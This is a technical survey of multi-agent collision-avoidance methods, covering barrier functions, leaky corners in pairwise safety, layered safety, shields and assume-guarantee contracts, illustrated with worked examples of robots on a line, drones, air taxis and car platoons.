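Three identical robots, A, B and C, are on a line, and any two must stay at least 1 metre apart. B stands still at 0 metres. A is at −1.5 metres and C is at 1.5 metres, and both are moving towards B at 2 metres per second. Each robot can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared, so A and C each travel another metre before they stop.

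Any two of these robots could stay safe if the third were absent. With only A and B on the line, A brakes while B accelerates to the right. The gap shrinks from 1.5 metres to exactly 1 metre after half a second, then grows. With only B and C, C can brake while B accelerates to the left, and the gap changes in the same way. Without B, A and C stop at −0.5 and 0.5, 1 metre apart.

With all three present, A and C still cannot stop before −0.5 and 0.5. B would then have to be at or above 0.5 to keep its distance from A, and at or below −0.5 to keep its distance from C. If B is between them at position b, its two margins are

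b − 0.5 and −0.5 − b.

The two margins add up to −1 wherever B goes. If B stays at 0, both are −0.5, and moving improves one only by worsening the other. All three gaps are large enough when the run begins, but no policy can prevent a later violation.

### Safe sets and barrier functions for a pair

*Reachability analysis* calculates from which states a system can still avoid danger. For two agents, Choi and colleagues apply it to the relative state s, which describes where one agent is and how it moves as seen from the other. They define

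V(s) = max over both agents' actions of (min over time of their distance).

V is the closest approach when both agents do their best to stay apart. If V is below the required distance r_safety, a violation is unavoidable. The relative states where V is at least r_safety form the pair's *safe set*. For A and B, V is exactly 1 metre. If A started 0.1 metres closer, V would be 0.9 metres, and the pair could not stay safe even though the present gap of 1.4 metres is large enough.

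Choi and colleagues also compute a cautious version, V_worst, in which one agent tries to avoid a second agent that chooses the most dangerous actions.

A *control barrier function* turns a safe set into a limit on actions while the agents are running. It is a function h that is at least zero in the safe set, and the agents may only choose actions for which

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0,

where γ is a positive constant. With γ = 0.5 per second, h may fall by at most 1 per second when it is 2, by at most 0.1 per second when it is 0.2, and not at all when it is 0. For h to qualify, a permitted action must exist in every state. Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies*, restate the standard theorem that a sufficiently smooth controller obeying this limit never leaves the safe set.

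Choi and colleagues use h = V − r_safety, which accounts for braking and turning. Distance alone would be a poor choice of h for robots with momentum, because a robot moving at 2 metres per second cannot stop at once when the limit tightens. Choi and colleagues computed V for two air taxis in under an hour, before any flight.

### The leaky corner

One such calculation can serve every pair of identical agents, but a team state can be unsafe even when every pair is in its safe set. The three robots on the line are an example. With B in the middle and the same speeds, the pairwise conditions require A and C to start at least 3 metres apart. But B needs 1 metre on each side, so A and C must stop at least 2 metres apart, which requires them to start at least 4 metres apart. The pairwise conditions therefore miss the unsafe states in which A and C start between 3 and 4 metres apart.

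Researchers in reachability analysis call such a region a *leaky corner*. Choi and colleagues demonstrate one with three simulated air taxis. Two of them avoided each other when alone. With a third nearby, all three pairs started inside their safe sets and every aircraft tried to avoid the others, but some still came closer together than the minimum distance.

Finding leaky corners without repeating the analysis for the whole group is an open problem. The relative state of three air taxis has nine variables, so a grid with 50 values per variable would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ cells, compared with 312.5 million for a pair. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a robot has to combine pairwise conditions while it is operating, and that pairwise coordinates do not directly represent the joint geometry.

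The problem also arises with barrier functions that do not come from reachability analysis. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) explains that a drone may be able to satisfy each constraint alone but not all of them together, because they require accelerations in conflicting directions. A small linear program can check at any moment whether the drone can satisfy them all. *Feasibility and Singularity in High-Order Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about conflicting constraints for drones with limited thrust.

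### Contradictory demands and limited brakes

*A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why there may be no action that satisfies all the constraints. The constraints can contradict one another, however large an acceleration the vehicles could produce, or they can be consistent but require more acceleration than the vehicles have.

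Which of these applies on the line depends on who chooses the actions. Suppose A and C already brake as hard as they can and B decides alone. If u is B's acceleration to the right, A's approach requires u ≥ 2 and C's approach requires u ≤ −2, so the two requirements contradict each other. If one controller chooses for all three robots, stronger brakes on A and C would solve the problem, so the conflict comes from limited braking.

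*Farkas' lemma* gives a general test for contradictions. Constraints of the form "left side ≤ number" contradict one another exactly when they can be multiplied by non-negative weights and added so that the left sides cancel and the right side is negative. B's constraints are −u ≤ −2 and u ≤ −2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −4, so they contradict each other.

Zhong and colleagues argue that contradictions become more likely from seven drones onwards, because each drone has three controls and there are then at least as many pairs as controls. Ten drones have 45 pairwise constraints and 30 controls, so there are at least 15 independent weighted combinations of the constraints whose left sides cancel. The constraints contradict each other only if some such combination has non-negative weights and a negative right side.

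In the centralised problem that Zhong and colleagues analyse, the drones can satisfy every pairwise constraint at once by accelerating strongly enough away from a common point, provided that they are moving, none flies vertically and their predicted positions differ. Under these conditions, only engine limits can cause a conflict. The argument about growing teams therefore does not show that contradictions become more common.

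Drones that each choose their own action can still face a contradiction like B's. Zhong and colleagues propose a method for this decentralised setting that adds a constraint to steer the drones towards compatible actions. In dense simulations, it left drones without a permitted action much less often than existing methods did.

### Layered safety

Since leaky corners are hard to calculate, Choi and colleagues train agents to stay out of situations where they could occur. Their *layered safety* method has three parts:

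1. A learned policy proposes actions and tries not to be close to several neighbours at once.
2. Each agent picks its most urgent neighbour, the one with the lowest V − r_safety.
3. A safety filter adjusts the proposed action so that the barrier condition holds for that pair.

The training uses a *conflict range*, r_conflict. Beyond this distance, V_worst is never below r_safety, so even the other agent's most dangerous behaviour cannot force a violation. For the drones, r_conflict is 1 metre, twice the required distance. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, r_conflict is 4,600 feet.

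A proposition supports this choice. If agent i and each neighbour are in their pairwise safe set, and at most one neighbour is dangerous in the worst case, then agent i can avoid all its neighbours. It cooperates with the dangerous one, and the others keep away from agent i whatever it does.

In the printed definition of V_worst, agent i does the avoiding and the neighbour is the adversary, which reverses the roles in this argument. Suppose that B can accelerate at 10 metres per second squared and that no robot can exceed 2 metres per second. B could then escape A alone or C alone, however they behaved. Under the printed definition, neither would count as dangerous, and the proposition would wrongly imply that B is safe. With the roles as in the proof, both count as dangerous because neither can stop in time if B moves towards it, so the proposition correctly does not apply to B.

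Even with this correction, the result covers only collisions that involve agent i. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that two of its neighbours may still hit each other while avoiding agent i or other agents.

When two or more neighbours are within the conflict range, the training reward includes a penalty for each one that is approaching:

(r_conflict − distance) × distance × closing speed.

For a drone 0.8 metres away that approaches at 0.5 metres per second, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. A single neighbour causes no penalty, because the filter can handle one pair. The first half of training uses no filter or penalty, so that the agents can learn the task. The filter then starts with a required distance of zero, which gradually rises to its final value.

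In the filter, both agents of a pair compute the same two actions, which together satisfy the barrier condition and are as close as possible to the ones their policies proposed. Each agent then carries out its own action. This works if the two agents have picked each other. On the line, B is the most urgent neighbour for both A and C, but B can pick only one of them. If it picks A, it accelerates towards C, whose action was computed on the assumption that B would move away. The filter therefore cannot resolve the conflict once it arises, and safety depends on the policy avoiding it.

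### Drones and air taxis

Choi and colleagues first compared nine ways of training simulated drones, with 100 runs per scenario. The filter prevented every violation except in runs that began with one, so the comparison is mainly about efficiency. With six drones, those trained without the filter or a penalty had several neighbours within the conflict range in 21.9 percent of instances and reached an average of 2.11 of three waypoints. The proposed training lowered the share to 15.1 percent and raised the average to 2.42 waypoints.

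Most of this gain comes from the filter and its gradual introduction, since training with them but without the penalty gave a share of 16.9 percent and 2.33 waypoints. Penalising every intervention by the filter reduced the share to 6.9 percent, but the drones reached only 1.74 waypoints. In a scenario with three drones, the version without a penalty was slightly faster than the proposed one.

Choi and colleagues also tested policies trained with four drones on teams of eight. Their method had no near-collisions (distances below r_safety) in 25 runs, and every drone reached its goal. Near-collisions made up 9.1 percent of the recorded data for DG-PPO, which learns its barrier function without a model of the drones, and 8.8 percent for a hand-designed barrier function. Choi and colleagues write that their method "guarantees 100% safety" here, but if the 25 runs are independent, its failure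 rate per run could still be as high as 11 percent at 95 percent confidence.

In a flight test, three small Crazyflie drones had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. They took 12.95 seconds with the proposed policy and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second flight took longer because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were using, so that drone had to come round again.

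Air taxis are harder to keep apart because they turn slowly and cannot stop in the air. At their normal speed of 57 metres per second, their tightest turn has a radius of 570 metres, more than the required separation of 1,500 feet (457 metres). Choi and colleagues simulated eight aircraft merging into one corridor and sixteen in two crossing corridors, with 25 runs per policy.

| Scenario | Training | Mean travel time (seconds) | Near-collisions (% of data) | Several neighbours in conflict range (%) |
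|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | No filter, no penalty | 675.6 | 0.055 | 2.4 |
| Merging | Filter, no penalty | 617.9 | 0.042 | 5.5 |
| Merging | Filter and penalty | 450.5 | 0.021 | 3.2 |
| Crossing | No filter, no penalty | 987.4 | 0.058 | 2.1 |
| Crossing | Filter, no penalty | 780.5 | 0.129 | 3.8 |
| Crossing | Filter and penalty | 660.8 | 0.056 | 1.6 |

The full method was the fastest in both scenarios and more than halved near-collisions when the aircraft merged. But in the crossing corridors, its near-collision rate was almost the same as that of the policy trained without safety measures. Near-collisions still occurred in both scenarios, so the aircraft did not always satisfy their pairwise requirements.

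The method also covers only horizontal movement. In the flight test, a motion-capture system supplied the positions that the drones' own sensors would normally measure. Choi and colleagues did not study the effect of limited communication range.

### Theorems that cover every pair

Several results from 2026 guarantee safety for all pairs at once, but each depends on a condition that the example on the line does not meet.

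*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned policy that sets short-term targets with a fixed controller that enforces safety. For each constraint, the controller keeps the safety margin equal to a non-negative *slack* μ, so the margin cannot become negative. The states where every margin equals its slack form the *constraint manifold*. The controller cancels any motion that would leave this manifold, corrects small errors, and uses the remaining freedom to approach the target.

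According to the theorem, the whole team stays safe if every agent starts on its own constraint manifold and applies this controller. A central assumption is that the constraints at their limit act on each agent's controls in independent directions. An agent can therefore have no more such constraints than it has controls.

On the line, B has one control and two constraints at their limit. If the developer adds no further buffer, the distance this method requires between A and B is the minimum gap plus the pair's braking distance, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 metres. A and B start exactly this far apart, as do B and C, so the assumption fails at the start. Guo and colleagues explain that the controller then finds only a least-squares compromise. By symmetry, B would stay where it is and come too close to both neighbours.

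More controls do not always help. A robot moving in a plane has two controls, but neighbours approaching from exactly opposite sides constrain the same direction, so the assumption still fails. Guo and colleagues also assume that the required action is within the robot's physical limits.

The proof has another gap. The required distance depends on the closing speed, so the controller needs to know each neighbour's acceleration, but the theorem assumes only that agents observe their neighbours' positions and velocities.

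In six simulated tasks, between 98.6 and 99.9 percent of agents stayed safe for the whole run. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to discrete time steps, imprecise estimates, controllers that consider only the three nearest neighbours, and cases with too many active constraints. Policies trained with three agents remained almost as safe with up to 21. These percentages count agents, not runs, so at 99 percent a team of 21 would average 0.21 unsafe agents per run.

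Koulong (2026), in *Scalable Tube-Tightened Multi-Agent Safety via Certified Constraint Reduction*, reduces the work of checking many constraints by keeping a few and proving that every action that satisfies them also satisfies the rest. For example, if a robot's horizontal and vertical accelerations must each be at least 1, their sum is at least 2, so a separate requirement that the sum be at least 1.5 is unnecessary. The proof again uses non-negative weights.

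On the line, neither of B's two constraints implies the other, so the method keeps both and finds no permitted action. The theorem still holds because it covers only actions that the reduced set allows, and here there are none. Its guarantee of continued safety requires the robots to apply actions that satisfy all the constraints throughout the run, which they cannot do here. If the reduced problem has no solution, the method goes back to the full set, which helps only if the full problem has a solution.

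In a simulation with ten agents and four obstacles, Koulong reduced the average number of constraints from 13 to 2.8 without violations. However, the agents always stayed at least 1.75 metres apart, and the required distance was only 0.1 metres. The same was true without any filter, so the simulation does not test conflicts between agents. The main benefit is speed. When the controller planned 40 steps ahead with 13 constraints per step, the calculation took 4.9 milliseconds instead of 401.

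Cheng and colleagues explicitly assume that the joint problem has a solution in every state, and under that assumption they prove that all agents avoid collisions, stay connected and reach their targets. They call the assumption standard in the field, but it does not hold for the start on the line.

Developers can sometimes make such an assumption true by keeping a larger distance. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, do this for robots that cross a shared zone along straight corridors. They merge all pairwise margins hᵢⱼ into one function,

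h = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κhᵢⱼ),

which is never larger than the smallest margin. With three margins of 1 and κ = 1, h is 1 − ln 3 ≈ −0.1, so the merged limit rejects a safe state. With κ = 10, h is 0.89.

Merging gives the controller a single constraint, but the robots may still be unable to brake hard enough to satisfy it. Rostomyan and colleagues therefore let the controller violate the merged constraint and prove a bound on the violation. Part of this bound comes from limited braking and remains however heavily the controller penalises violations. The researchers enlarge the safety margin to compensate, so the robots still meet the original requirement. In the example on the line, this would mean keeping A and C at least 4 metres apart while they approach B at this speed.

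### What pairwise repair can miss

Suppose a developer repairs a shared policy using runs with only two robots. The developer trains each robot to move right when another approaches from the left, and left when another approaches from the right. Both repairs pass a retest with two robots, but if robots A and C approach robot B from the left and right at the same time, B has no safe action.

A and C are the robots that need to change, and they must brake while they are still at least 4 metres apart. They cannot learn this from pairwise counterexamples, because B can get out of A's way if C is absent, and A and C need only 3 metres if B is absent.

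Gangopadhyay and colleagues reduce this risk by simulating the whole team and penalising every violation in a run. Two parts of their method can still fail in a leaky corner. The check for irrecoverable starts would accept the start on the line, because that start violates no requirement yet. The repair for agents that must give up their goal begins at the saddle state, when it may be too late to brake. The repair would then never succeed, and the developer might conclude that it needs more training.

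To recognise these cases, a developer could adapt the linear program for drones to check, at every step of a failed run, whether any joint action satisfies all the pairwise barrier conditions. If none exists from some step onwards, training should start before that step and include all the agents involved. A search for new counterexamples could also favour states where each pair can meet its own condition but the group cannot meet all the conditions at once.

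Testing every group of three robots would not be enough either, because a group of four may be unable to stay safe even when any three of its members could. Suppose three neighbours close in on a robot in a plane from evenly spaced directions and stop 0.9 metres from it. If only two of them were present, the robot could leave through the open side. With all three there, each gap between neighbours is 1.56 metres wide, but the robot would need 2 metres to pass between two of them while keeping the required distance from both.

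## Dividing a shared requirement into duties for each agent

In the example of the three robots on a line, B cannot move away from A and C at the same time. A developer can avoid such conflicts by deciding in advance what each robot must do on its own. Suppose A must stay at or below −1 metre, B at 0, and C at or above 1 metre. If every robot meets its duty, each pair is at least 1 metre apart. A *contract* is a set of duties, one per agent, that together imply the shared requirement.

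The contract is only useful if the robots can keep it. A needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second, so it has to start braking at −2 metres. In the example, its initial position was −1.5 metres, so it was already too late to brake. The developer therefore has to check that each agent can keep its duty from the start, and then prevent the learned policy from breaking it, both of which a shield can do.

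### Computing a shield

To compute a shield, the developer needs a finite model that lists the states, the actions and every state that could follow each action. The model doesn't need to include how likely each next state is. The calculation starts with all states that satisfy the requirement, removes each state in which every action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. The remaining states, which Brorholt and colleagues call *winning states*, are all the states from which the agents can satisfy the requirement for ever.

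For example, suppose a car approaches a wall at up to 3 cells per step. In each step, it first changes its speed by at most 1, then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. Let (d, v) mean that the car has d free cells ahead and a speed of v.

1. The first pass removes (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3), because the car would hit the wall in the next step even if it braked.
2. The second pass removes (2, 3), because braking leads to (0, 2), which is no longer in the set.
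3. The third pass removes nothing, so the calculation ends.

The shield permits every action that is certain to lead to another winning state. At (4, 2), braking leads to (3, 1) and coasting to (2, 2), so the shield permits both. Accelerating leads to (1, 3), from which a crash is unavoidable, so the shield blocks it two steps before the crash would happen.

### One shield for the whole team

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) applied this calculation to teams. Its *central shield* checks the joint action of all agents and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. Suppose two agents stand in neighbouring cells of a corridor, and the right one tries to move left while the other stays. The shield makes both stay, and the right agent receives a penalty because its action was changed.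 The shield's model contains only the distance between the agents and how each joint action changes it, so the agents still have to learn everything else about their environment.

On four grid maps with two agents, a learning method without a shield averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in the final evaluation, and the central shield prevented them all. With a simpler learning method, raising the collision penalty instead of using a shield did not reliably eliminate collisions, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

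ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, suppose the cars in Brorholt and colleagues' platoon have speeds that are even numbers from −10 to 20 metres per second, and the gaps between them are whole numbers of metres between 0 and 200. Two cars then have 16 × 16 × 199 safe states, or about 51,000. Each further car multiplies this by 16 × 199 = 3,184, so three cars have about 162 million safe states and ten cars have about 5 × 10³².

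To cover larger teams, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also divided the map into blocks, each with a *factored shield* that monitors only the agents inside it. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise stays where it is. With four agents, too many for a central shield, the factored shields prevented every collision in 20,000 training runs. Without them, the agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in another. On all four grid maps, agents took more steps with factored shields than with a central shield, possibly because of delays at borders. Each factored shield also needs the positions and intended moves of all agents in its block, so the agents depend on constant communication.

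Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed this dependence by splitting a finished central shield into a separate list of permitted actions for each agent. Their algorithm starts with one safe joint action and adds actions to the lists one at a time, provided that every combination the lists allow is safe. In the earlier example of two cars that each choose 0 (wait) or 1 (go), the algorithm might start with (0, 0). It can then add 1 to agent 1's list, because (1, 0) is safe. After that, it cannot add 1 to agent 2's list, because this would allow (1, 1). As a result, agent 1 may go and agent 2 must wait.

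The order in which the algorithm tries the actions determines which agent gets the right of way. That order doesn't depend on the reward, so the agent with more to gain may have to wait. The method also needs the central shield as input, which limits it to small teams.

### Duties in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield. In their platoon, car i observes its own speed, the speed of car i + 1 directly ahead, and the gap between them. Once a second it chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 metres per second squared. The front car drives at random, and every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

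The obvious duty for each car is to keep a safe gap to the car ahead. The rear car can do this, but a middle car cannot, because a crash from behind would leave it unable to get away if the car ahead reverses, so no local shield exists for it. Letting the middle car observe the gap behind it would not help, because it cannot make the driver behind brake.

The middle car needs to assume that the car behind will not hit it. This is legitimate if the shield of the car behind guarantees it, an argument known as *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Brorholt and colleagues apply it in a fixed order:

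1. Compute a shield with which car 1, at the back, keeps its duty whatever the other cars do.
2. Restrict the model to what can still happen if car 1 keeps its duty, and compute a shield for car 2 in this smaller model.
3. Continue towards the front. Each car may rely on the duties of the cars behind it, but not on those of the cars ahead.

The proof follows the same order. Car 1 keeps its duty because its shield works in the full model. Car 2's shield works in the restricted model, and car 1's shield prevents everything that model excludes. Removing possible events cannot make a safe system unsafe, so car 2 also keeps its duty in the real platoon. The same step applies to car 3 and every car after it.

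Without a fixed order among the agents, the argument can be circular. Suppose two cars approach a crossing, and each has a duty not to collide with the other. If each car's shield may assume that the other car keeps its duty, neither shield has a collision to prevent, so both permit "go" and the cars collide. With a fixed order, car 1's shield may assume nothing about car 2, so it has to make car 1 wait until car 2 has crossed. Car 2's shield may assume that car 1 keeps its duty.

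Computing separate shields takes much less time than computing a central one. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars and stopped after 12 hours, when the calculation was less than 3 percent complete. They then lowered the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, which leaves about a sixteenth of the states by the count above. For this smaller problem, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full range of gaps, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds. The cars are alike, so the same shield could serve all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten.

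The duties also make training easier. If no car hits the one ahead, a car's observations depend only on the cars in front of it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore train the policies one after another from front to back, the opposite order from the shields. Each run is scored by the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds, and lower is better as long as the cars stay safe. The best score was 26,435, or an average gap of about 29 metres. Random driving under the same shields gave about 80 metres. The best team trained using MAPPO and a penalty, but no shield, got the average gap below 19 metres by risking a crash.

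In a second experiment, the order is less obvious. Ten units of a chemical plant pass material to one another, and each can close its inlets but not its outlets. No tank may overflow, and units 9 and 10 must never run empty because they supply the consumers. Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone, since its outside supplier delivers less than the consumers may take. Brorholt and colleagues therefore gave every unit the duty not to run empty. Units 1 to 3 can meet this duty without help, units 4 and 5 rely on them, and so on down the network. Computing the shields took less than a second.

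In both experiments, the researchers wrote the duties themselves. They call finding duties "an art" and leave automating the search to future work.

### Duties that depend on one another

Some teams have no suitable order. Suppose two robots carry a table that falls if one steps forward while the other waits, and each robot's duty is to keep its own end up. The first robot in the order would have to keep its end up whatever the other does, but it cannot ensure this by either stepping or waiting. Both robots still fulfil their duties if they both step or both wait.

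Adalat and colleagues handle such cases by checking all duties together. Duties may refer to time, as in "always stay on the plate" or "stay on the plate until the runner arrives". The method turns each duty into a *monitor*, a small program that follows the run and detects when the agent has permanently broken the duty. Each state in the calculation combines the state of the environment with the states of all monitors.

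The calculation again removes states until a largest safe set remains. A state stays only if no duty is broken and each agent can be given a non-empty list of permitted actions such that every combination of actions from these lists leads back into the set. The two robots pass this test with the lists {step} and {step}. They would fail if both lists were {step, wait}, since one robot might then step while the other waits.

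Adalat and colleagues certify a contract if its duties together imply the shared requirement and the starting state is in the final set. The calculation rejects two lists that both contain "go" because they allow the cars to collide, so the false argument about the crossing fails this check.

The soundness proof is by induction over time. The run starts in the set, and any combination of permitted actions from a state in the set leads to another state in the set, so the team never leaves it. No agent breaks its duty in any of these states, and the duties together imply the shared requirement, so the requirement holds throughout the run. The agents do not have to communicate while they act, because the proof covers every combination of actions that their lists allow.

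In the 0/1 example, one contract could commit agent 2 to 0. Agent 2 then has the list {0} and agent 1 has the list {0, 1}, so agent 1 may choose 1. A second contract could commit agent 1 to 0 instead. Unlike the splitting algorithm of Melcer and colleagues, the method uses the reward to choose between the two contracts.

The developer builds a library of certified contracts before training. The learner tries each contract for a few runs and then favours those with the highest recent team reward, with a bonus for contracts it has not used lately. It switches contracts only between runs, so every run, including those during training, is safe from start to finish. Adalat and colleagues prove that if some contract in the library permits the best safe policy, the best policy available under the library is as good, but they do not prove that the learner will find it.

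### Duties for holding doors and keeping routes clear

For Pressure Plate, the earlier task with two door holders and a runner, Adalat and colleagues certified a contract with these duties:

- Each of the two door holders stays on its plate until the team reaches the goal.
- The runner enters or passes a door only while its way back is open.

The runner's shield can now permit it to go through a door, because the holder's shield prevents the holder from leaving. The example does not need mutual assumptions, because the runner relies on the holders but they can keep their duties without relying on anyone. The fixed order of Brorholt and colleagues should therefore also work here if someone supplies the same duties.

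In the routing task Connector, some duties concern pairs of agents. Two agents lay trails across a 5-by-5 grid, and one of them has reserved a cell. The requirement that a reserved route stay clear belongs to the route's owner, but only the other agent can violate it, so no shield for the owner can prevent a violation. The candidate duties therefore include ones such as "agent 1 keeps agent 0's route clear", which assign the requirement to the agent that can fulfil it. In the railway task Flatland, similar duties specify which train yields to which. Each ordered pair of agents can have its own duty, so ten agents could have 90.

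| Task | Shared requirement | Contracts checked | Certified | Independent limits possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | every gap stays in range | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | nobody tries to lift food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Flatland | no train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Connector | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | no |
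| RWARE (warehouse) | empty robots make way for loaded ones | 1,369 | 16 | no |
| Pressure Plate | the runner can get back out | 2 | 1 | no |

In tasks where independent limits were possible, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those limits, and almost as much as a central controller with a central shield. In the other three tasks, the search found at least one contract that guarantees the requirement. Training with contracts took about as long as training with ordinary shields, excluding the time spent building the library.

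The learner has fewer real choices than there are certified contracts. At most two certified contracts in any task contained duties stricter than the shared requirement itself, and none did in the warehouse task. The warehouse requirement already consists of one duty per robot, and a shield is possible there because the duties are checked together.

In every task except the warehouse, the number of contracts checked is one more than the researchers' limit, so other contracts may exist. For Pressure Plate the limit was one, so this task does not show that the search can find a useful contract among thousands. The warehouse figure of 1,369 would result from 37 possible duties for each of the two robots (37 × 37). Ten such robots would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ contracts, too many for an exhaustive search.

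The tasks are also small, with two or three learning agents each. The platoon has three cars with speeds between 0 and 2 metres per second and gaps of up to 20 metres. The cars cannot reverse, which may be why independent limits are possible here but not in Brorholt and colleagues' platoon. Certifying a contract requires the joint states of the whole team, and the monitors add more states, so the method brings back the exponential growth that the fixed order avoids. For a large team, a developer would do better to look for an order first and check duties together only within small groups that have no such order.

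### What each agent needs to know

Each agent has to work out its own list of permitted actions while the team is running. In the 0/1 example this is easy because the lists never change. In Pressure Plate, the runner's list depends on whether a door is open, so the runner has to see the door or deduce its state from earlier observations. Adalat and colleagues explicitly require this when their shields are used without communication.

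*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) shows that the right division of duties can depend on what each agent can observe. In one example, two agents must choose the same action in one situation and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the situations apart. Agent 2, which knows less, should therefore commit to a fixed action so that agent 1 can adapt and keep the team safe. If agent 1 committed instead, agent 2 would have to adapt without knowing which situation they were in.

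Trying every way of assigning commitments is impractical when there are many states, so Melcer and colleagues translate the choice into a logical formula and give it to a solver. When agents observe different things, the general problem is undecidable, so any method that always stops will sometimes report failure even though a shield exists.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tested how the distance agents can see affects their shields. Three agents moved at random on a grid of 4 by 4 cells, nine of which contained obstacles. Each agent's shield tracked every situation consistent with its observations and permitted only actions that were safe in all of them. The shields prevented all collisions, which occurred in 96.9 percent of runs without a shield. But when the agents could see only one cell in each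 direction, a shield ran out of permitted actions in 41.4 percent of runs. With a range of two cells, this fell to 2.2 percent, and the share of runs in which all agents reached their targets rose from 25.6 to 53.3 percent.

A more cautious shield never ran out of actions in these tests, but it mostly made the agents stand still. In more than 99 percent of runs, at least one agent failed to reach its target.

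A shield can sometimes use memory in place of observation. In another example, Yang and Yoshida use a fixed timetable to guide two agents past each other, although neither agent observes anything. Each agent's shield only has to count the steps.

### Shields compared with repair

A shield rules out all failures in its model, for any policy, from the first training run, and the guarantee still holds after retraining. Repair removes only the failures found so far, and a repaired policy needs new tests after every update.

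The guarantee requires a finite model that includes everything that can happen, while repair needs only a simulator. Gangopadhyay and colleagues could therefore repair walkers that apply continuous forces, although a grid model of such a robot would be enormous. The guarantee also holds only while the real agents and their surroundings behave as the model assumes.

Two other methods relax the need for a known model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates next-state probabilities from samples and computes a shield that works for every set of probabilities consistent with those samples. Its guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. The method treats the system as a single decision-maker, so it does not divide duties among agents. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn a shield for a cooperating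 team without a given model or safety specification, but every agent has to observe the full state.

Contracts can also set a minimum probability of success. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, divide a task into subtasks and set such a minimum for each. If six subtasks must succeed in turn, and each has at least a 0.99 probability of success from every state in which it can begin, the team succeeds with a probability of at least 0.94. An agent that falls short can hand its subtask to another without affecting the rest of the contract. All final test runs succeeded in three benchmarks, but Klukas and Neary point out that the probabilities are estimates from test runs, not certified lower bounds. The contracts concern finishing the task, and the method assumes that only the agents assigned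 to the current subtask act while the others stay out of the way. It therefore does not address collisions between agents that move at the same time.

A developer can use a shield and repair together. Yang and Yoshida trained two agents on a small grid without a shield and added one afterwards. These agents reached their targets about as often as agents trained with the shield from the start, and neither team had any collisions. A developer therefore does not always have to retrain a team to add a shield. Repair could still help such a team, because the shield has less to correct when a policy rarely proposes unsafe actions.

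Knowing the set of winning states would also improve the repair. Like Li and Azizan's safety value, the set identifies irrecoverable starting states. In counterexamples with recoverable starting states, the last winning state is the latest point from which a correction can guarantee safety, and it may come well before the saddle state.

A contract could help even without a shield. Each duty is a local specification, so the search for counterexamples can compute its margin from one agent's state or actions. If two cars collide, at least one has broken its duty, and the repair can correct that car instead of penalising both. For the robots on the line, the search would report a violation by A as soon as A passed −1 metre, whether or not B was near. The search would still have to include the whole team, because teammates may influence whether an agent keeps its duty.
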